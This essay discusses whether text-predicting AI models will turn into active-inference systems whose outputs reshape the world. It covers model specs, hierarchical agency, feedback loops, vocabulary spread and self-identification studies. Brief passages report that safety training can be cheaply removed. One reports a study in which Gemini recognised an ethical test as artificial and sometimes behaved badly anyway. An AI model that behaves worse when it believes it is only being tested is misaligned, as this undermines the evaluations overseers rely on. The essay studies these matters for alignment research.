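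OpenAI settles conflicts between people by rank. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This answers the question from the Sydney case of whether Microsoft had in effect rented its chatbot to Roose. Under rules like these it had, with conditions. Such rules don't help when a developer's own instructions conflict because different parts of the company wanted different things.

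OpenAI has written a passage about conflict inside one person that could almost be a reply to Kulveit and Hadshar. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI doesn't want a model that only follows the letter of its instructions or chases immediate approval, or one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to more information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it later. But it must not treat its forecast of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

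This rules out the post's example of an assistant that books a horrible holiday to end a relationship. In the post's terms, the model follows the output of Σ, the person's own way of deciding, though it may first offer better information as input to Σ.

The model still has to choose which information to raise. A model that mentions regret before an angry email, but not before a fifth late night at the office, favors one part of the user over another. OpenAI's guidance is to raise such things "when appropriate", which leaves the choice to the model and renews Kulveit's 2018 concern about how an AI words its questions. The passage also treats decisions one at a time. Someone who talks to a model every day for years may come to want different things without making a decision that the model could respect or override.

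OpenAI now organises the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care, but Mowshowitz points out that these values, like the rules based on them, often conflict. His main criticism is that several principles already support the answers in many of the new examples, so the examples help little with the hard cases.

Anthropic takes another approach in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles, which he describes as rules of action, and he thinks the gap has widened if anything. An AI that relies on character does more of the weighing on its own. If its character is good, it may handle cases that rules miss, which could be part of what Kulveit found surprisingly sane. But the balance between a user's wants then depends on what training happened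 to produce, which Kulveit and Hadshar had warned about in models that learn to represent the whole person.

### A theory of agents made of agents

Kulveit would like something firmer than guidance in ordinary language, for a reason he gave in the discussion under his November 2024 post *Hierarchical Agency*. Suppose you want a learner to become less surprised by what it reads. You could give it a formula, such as a KL divergence to minimise, or tell it in English to adjust itself until its reading is less surprising and have another AI grade the results. Both work as training signals. But if you train very hard on the English version, you optimise for however the grader applies the word "surprising", and Kulveit expects this to drift away from what people mean by it. He thought that training on words like "honesty" had worked because there was fairly little of it compared with the earlier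 training on text.

Kulveit wants a theory of hierarchical agency, meaning agents made up of other agents, like a company and its departments or a person and their conflicting desires. After several drafts of an ordinary introduction stalled, he explained the idea to Claude and published the edited conversation. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" to decide what counts as an agent. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than any description in terms of physics, so it is useful to treat the cat as an agent. Hierarchical agency is present when it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents.

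Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract fails this requirement because a contract is not an agent. The objects must also have something like goals and beliefs, including goals about other levels, so that one can formally describe a company that wants more loyal employees. The theory must also be able to describe real situations, such as a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense. Social choice theory covers only the direction from the parts to the whole, and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames formalism describes actions better than goals. Kulveit hopes for something as simple and useful as game theory, which formalized conflict and cooperation after centuries of informal discussion. Ideally, it could also express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

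Kulveit gave a practical reason to want this soon in his interview with Filan. Companies and states treat people fairly well partly because they depend on human thinking, and that reason weakens if they move more of their thinking to AI. Governments funded by oil similarly tend to need their citizens less. Filan pointed out that Norway has plenty of oil and seems fine. Kulveit answered that such countries probably had decent institutions before they had oil. If he is right, it matters what rules companies and states have in place before they hand much of their thinking to AI.

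One commenter doubted the premise, arguing that a single human mind is modelled very poorly as a group of agents, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. If so, the theory would be weaker as an account of an individual, though not as an account of companies. Richard Ngo, who has proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", had a smaller objection to the name. He thought "coalitional" was closer to Kulveit's demand for the same type of object at every level, because coalitions usually consist of smaller coalitions, as a political alliance consists of parties and the parties of factions, whereas each layer of a hierarchy can do something different.

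In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy disliked the dialogue format but agreed that somebody should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent. A good answer might show that we can treat a person as one agent, which would remove the worry about divided humans. Kosoy offered an extremely simple model. In this model, a decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option available. To test a group, you treat its members' decisions as one joint decision and apply the same criterion.

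Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each may have a good reason. For example, flipping is best for a player who wants the results to match but believes that the opponent can foresee a definite choice and will pick the opposite. As a pair, though, they show no intent, because their joint flip can't be better than all four possible results. It gives each result a probability of one quarter, so its value is the average of the four. If both had chosen heads, the pair would count as an agent that wanted two heads.

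The same test has an awkward result when applied to the person divided over how to spend the evening. Working late is a definite choice with a definite result, so some goal makes it the best option, and the person counts as a single agent who wants to work late. This would be true even if they neglected friendship and health every night. Kosoy meant her model only as a starting point, and she thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents. Answering Kulveit's question about how a whole should treat its parts would require a further condition, covering what happens to the parts that lose out.

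## Why a text predictor might become an active inference system

Kulveit and Hadshar's argument about language models has four steps, and they become less confident as it goes on. The first step is that simulators match generative models. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives this step no confidence rating but lists three remaining differences. Simulators supposedly don't act on the world. They learn in separate training runs, whereas a brain learns all the time. They also have no fixed priors that work like goals.

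The second step, rated "confident, borderline obvious", is that GPT already acts. It learns from text, and its output changes what text exists. People paste that output into web pages, carry out plans it wrote and pick up its phrases. If students everywhere learn from the same model, they may end up with much the same concepts.

In the third step, rated "moderately confident", Kulveit and Hadshar argue that the loop from action back to perception is open but will close. Developers train new models only occasionally, on old data, so a model learns little about the effects of its own text. It would learn more from web access, fine-tuning (further training) on conversations, or continual learning, in which a model keeps updating on live data. Kulveit and Hadshar expect developers to want continual learning because it lets a model adapt quickly to new information. Even without it, each generation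 of models trains on some text that the previous one influenced.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023), the paper that grew out of the essay, ranks three ways a model's outputs can feed back into training, from loosest to tightest. The outputs can reach the web and end up in the next model's training data, developers can fine-tune on user conversations, or the model can learn continually from its own outputs and the replies. The paper is stricter than the essay about web search, which it counts as only a minimal version of the loop because nothing the model does after release feeds into later training.

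Kulveit and Hadshar call the last step "speculative". A closed loop should make models more self-aware, since a system that affects its own inputs can predict them better if it models where the effects come from. The loop should also pull the world towards the model's predictions. Suppose GPT finds a great way to explain a formula. Many people learn it from ChatGPT and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next training run then reinforces whatever computation produces that explanation. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that GPT doesn't have to "want" anything for this to happen.

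### How far the world moves

A toy model, which isn't in the essay, shows how such a pull works and how strong it might be. Take two equally good explanations of the formula. Let m be the share of the time that the model gives the first one, and w the first one's share in the text that people publish. In each round, developers train the model on published text, and people pick up some of its habits:

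m' = m + a(w − m)

w' = w + b(m − w)

Here, a is how far training moves the model towards the text, and b is how far people move towards the model. Each round, b·m + a·w stays the same, while the gap between m and w shrinks to 1 − a − b times its previous size. So m and w converge to (b·m0 + a·w0)/(a + b), where m0 and w0 are their starting values.

Suppose the model starts at 0.8, the world starts at 0.2, and a is 0.5. If b is 0, people ignore the model and it ends up at 0.2, as a pure predictor should. If b is 0.05, both settle at about 0.25, with the world moving only a tenth as far as the model.

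The result is very different if training never revises the prediction (a = 0). The prediction and the world then both end at 0.8 however small b is, though with b at 0.05 it takes about 14 rounds to close half the gap. The world moves all the way to match the prediction, which is what is supposed to happen with a fixed prior.

### Does training reward changing the world?

In these equations, a habit gains no advantage from changing the world, and the rule that updates the model doesn't contain b. Kulveit and Hadshar go further than the equations and expect the next round of training to select computations that succeeded in moving the world's text closer to what they predict.

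That is harder to defend. When janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, examined what next-token training rewards, the answer was that training on human text is "consequence-blind". If a model's parameters θ affect the text it later learns from, its expected loss depends on them in two ways:

L(θ) = E_{o ~ D(θ)} [−ln p_θ(o)]

The model's parameters set the probability p_θ that it gives to each observation o, and they also influence D, the distribution the observations come from. Training adjusts only p_θ, so janus had seen no incentive in training for the model to make the world more predictable.

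This doesn't stop a model from thinking ahead. Working out the replies in a chess game, for instance, helps it predict the next move. But training won't teach a model to make its later predictions easier, and Caspar Oesterheld gave an example of this in the comments. Suppose a model predicts two items in turn. When the first is 0, the second is always 0, but when the first is 1, the second is hard to predict. A scheming predictor would say 0 more often for the first item to make the second easier. Training doesn't push the model to do this, because the second item depends on the true first item, not on the model's guess.

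*How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds that the assumption behind this no longer fully holds once the training text includes models' own output, and leaves open what happens then. Even so, the text is fixed during each training run, so training would reward a computation that merely predicted the popular explanation of the formula as much as one that had helped to spread it.

A weaker kind of selection still occurs. If people repeat one of the model's explanations and ignore another, the next model will train on more copies of the first. This preserves habits that people copy, whether or not those habits make the world more predictable. To reward a model for the effects of its text, developers would need a method that scores those effects, as reinforcement learning can.

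### Conversations, goals and bodies

Alec Tschantz, a commenter on the essay, thought the loop had in a sense already closed, because a language model reads its own output and can ask a question to get the kind of answer it predicts. Tschantz imagined a model writing a history of tool use while something keeps inserting improbable words. The model would steer the text back to something plausible, and if the insertions all concerned bronze, it would write about the Bronze Age.

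Filan put much the same point to Kulveit in 2024. Kulveit agreed that the loop closes during a conversation, but compared it to a short-term memory that is never stored, since the conversation doesn't change the model's parameters. The model's deeper concepts come mostly from pretraining, the long first stage on existing text, which has no such loop. He guessed that this leaves models confused about what they have caused. A model that makes up an expert will then treat the expert as real, because its own words look like any other input. People with delusions of control, who may feel that someone else is moving their hands, have a somewhat similar problem.

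So the loop can be closed to different degrees, and Kulveit said he wouldn't be surprised if models got better at understanding who they are over a long enough conversation.

Janus liked the essay but was unsure where the goals would come from. A predictor without fixed priors might still learn to make the world more predictable, but its goals would probably be quite different from those of animals or people. Janus suggested that developers might be able to give a model the fixed expectation that everything will turn out fine by human values, and then close the loop. Janus acknowledged that specifying that expectation would require solving the whole alignment problem.

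Kulveit told Filan that pretraining gives a model no real equivalent of fixed priors, but that later training is meant to fix some of its beliefs in place, such as what a helpful assistant would say. Filan found it hard to see these beliefs as fundamental when people can strip the safety training from a very large model for under a hundred dollars. Kulveit accepted that they are shallower than a person's priors, because a person builds a whole picture of the world with the priors already in place, while a chatbot gets them afterwards as a patch.

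But a patch may be enough to produce the pull. In the toy model, the pull only requires that m stays fixed, and developers can keep it fixed by training the same preference into every generation.

A third objection comes from Giovanni Pezzulo, who co-wrote a textbook on active inference with Karl Friston. He and several co-authors argued that living things learn their models by acting for a purpose. Their knowledge starts from moving and sensing, and from things mattering to them, which generative AI lacks. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as the loop tightens. They count every token sent to a user as a tiny action, and argue that a system can be physically situated in the world without a tangible body.

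A tighter feedback loop would address the objection that a text predictor is passive. It would do much less to show that anything matters to the model, because the model could learn more about its effects without gaining a reason to prefer some of them. That reason would again have to come from fixed priors.

### Chatbot words in human speech

A reader who nominated the essay for LessWrong's review of 2023 wrote that it seemed obvious in hindsight but hadn't been at the time, and singled out its predictions as insightful. The essay advanced to the vote, and LessWrong published the results in February 2025. Researchers have since gathered a fair amount of evidence on the predictions, and the best of it concerns the pull on the world.

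In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". The latest version covers 824,634 episodes up to April 2026, which a classifier had screened for unscripted talk. The researchers estimated how common these words would have been without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had earlier followed the same trend. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

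They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment was a single session with paid volunteers, so it didn't measure how long the habit lasts.

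The change may reach well beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT-4.1 model complete half-sentences from old news articles and compared its words with the real endings. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of 100,000 completions, while the journalists had used it in 16. The 20 words the model overused most in each language then became more common in the news in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, these words rose by 15.1 percent on average, while comparison words fell by 4.5 percent. Some of the later articles may be partly machine-written, so the podcasts are better evidence that people themselves have changed.

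Machine-written text that gets into the next training set also matters for the first of Kulveit's three routes, and there is plenty of it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

So b is above zero. But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reviews research that doesn't fit the simple picture. This research traces the overused words to training on human ratings and finds that the original training text doesn't explain them. The preference that spread was therefore one that developers added after the original training, more like a shallow fixed prior than a prediction learned from the world.

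The other finding is that use of "delve" fell back after mid-2024, to 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in a sample of all topics. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid a word that had become known as a sign of AI, and they note that OpenAI's later models use it much less. The toy model includes neither reaction, since its people only move towards the machine. If Yakura and colleagues are right, embarrassment and product decisions drove the feedback, and prediction error played little part. Use of other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", has stayed elevated.

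### How models learn who they are

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate self-awareness with a thought experiment in which you can see only the feeds from dozens of security cameras and have to work out which person on the screens is you. Knowing your hair colour would help, but waving your hand and seeing who waves would probably help more. Filan pointed out that you could look for the person at the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that you could find yourself without acting, but thought the ways of doing so were slower and less reliable.

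Language models mostly get the hair-colour kind of evidence. In 2024 Kulveit said that a model trained on internet text should guess by default that it is ChatGPT, because that is the assistant it has read most about, and that this was already happening. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong study from March 2026, tested 102 models with 32 prompts such as "What is your name?", without instructions that would reveal the answer. At least once, 38 of the models identified as a different model. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77 percent of its answers.

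A larger follow-up, *who do llms self identify as*, asked 190 models eight questions in eight languages, five times each. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but wrong names made up only about 8 percent of all answers. The median model gave a wrong name less than 1 percent of the time. Most of the mistaken models claimed to be ChatGPT or Claude.

Both studies mention active inference as part of the explanation, but distillation, which means training one model on another's output, explains some cases better. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 models get their name wrong, the wrong name is "Claude" 95 to 100 percent of the time, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. According to *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, the later Kimi K3 reproduces dated product codes for Claude that the real Claude models never give when describing themselves.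 Distillation is a kind of feedback loop, since one model's output trains another, but it gives the second model a false self-model.

Some mistakes can occur without a loop. A commenter on the March study reported that models trained on text from before 2022, and never told their name, may claim to be Siri or Alexa. They can't have learned that from other chatbots' conversations. They seem to infer that they are an assistant and name one from their training text.

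The essay opens with a more demanding scenario, in which GPT encounters its own words and begins to notice that it wrote them. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested something close to this by asking ten models whether they had written a given text. Only four ever named themselves as the author, accuracy was rarely above chance, and the models leaned heavily towards naming GPT or Claude. Those models are now old, so the result is little evidence about the strongest ones of late 2026. But it suggests that several years of model-written text on the web had not been enough to teach models to recognise their own writing.

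Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, seems to better explain what models do get right about themselves, since developers can tell a model its name at that stage. The remaining errors also fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gets its name wrong only in Chinese, perhaps because less of its post-training was in Chinese and it still guesses from its original training text. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper that Kulveit co-wrote, says that a model's self-image depends on descriptions in its training text, on post-training and on the prompt, which is a broader list of causes than the essay gave.

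*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, published on LessWrong in July 2026, combines the two explanations. It treats models as predictors whose outputs close a control loop with the world, but traces their self-modelling to post-training, because an assistant that has to please people must predict what they expect, including what they expect of it. On this account, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is something the predictor expects to happen through its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. According to the essay, this doesn't yet cover long-term goals such as winning an Olympic medal, which the person may at first think unlikely.

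The essay's main evidence is a Google DeepMind study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that an ethical test was artificial and sometimes behaved badly anyway. It behaved badly more often when it took the test for a puzzle or a simulation than when it suspected a trap. The essay attributes this to Gemini continuing the scene in whatever way fitted best. That is plausible, but a model with ordinary goals might also behave badly if it thought nothing real was at stake, and the essay has no experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

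Post-training is also partly a feedback loop. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a score and changes as a result, which is closer to learning by acting than to learning by reading about oneself. Kulveit and colleagues count this as a minimal version of the loop, since the consequences come from a rater or a training environment and not from the world after release. The model also learns from reward, whereas the essay describes learning from prediction error.

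Continual learning, the tightest of the proposed routes, would let a model keep learning from the world after release, but ordinary chatbots don't work that way. *The Artificial Self* still describes systems that a user can reset, after which they remember nothing of the exchange. Memory tools carry some information forward without changing the model. A fairer test of the essay's prediction would be to give two models the same post-training, let only one keep learning from its own conversations, and see which could better tell its own effects from everyone else's.
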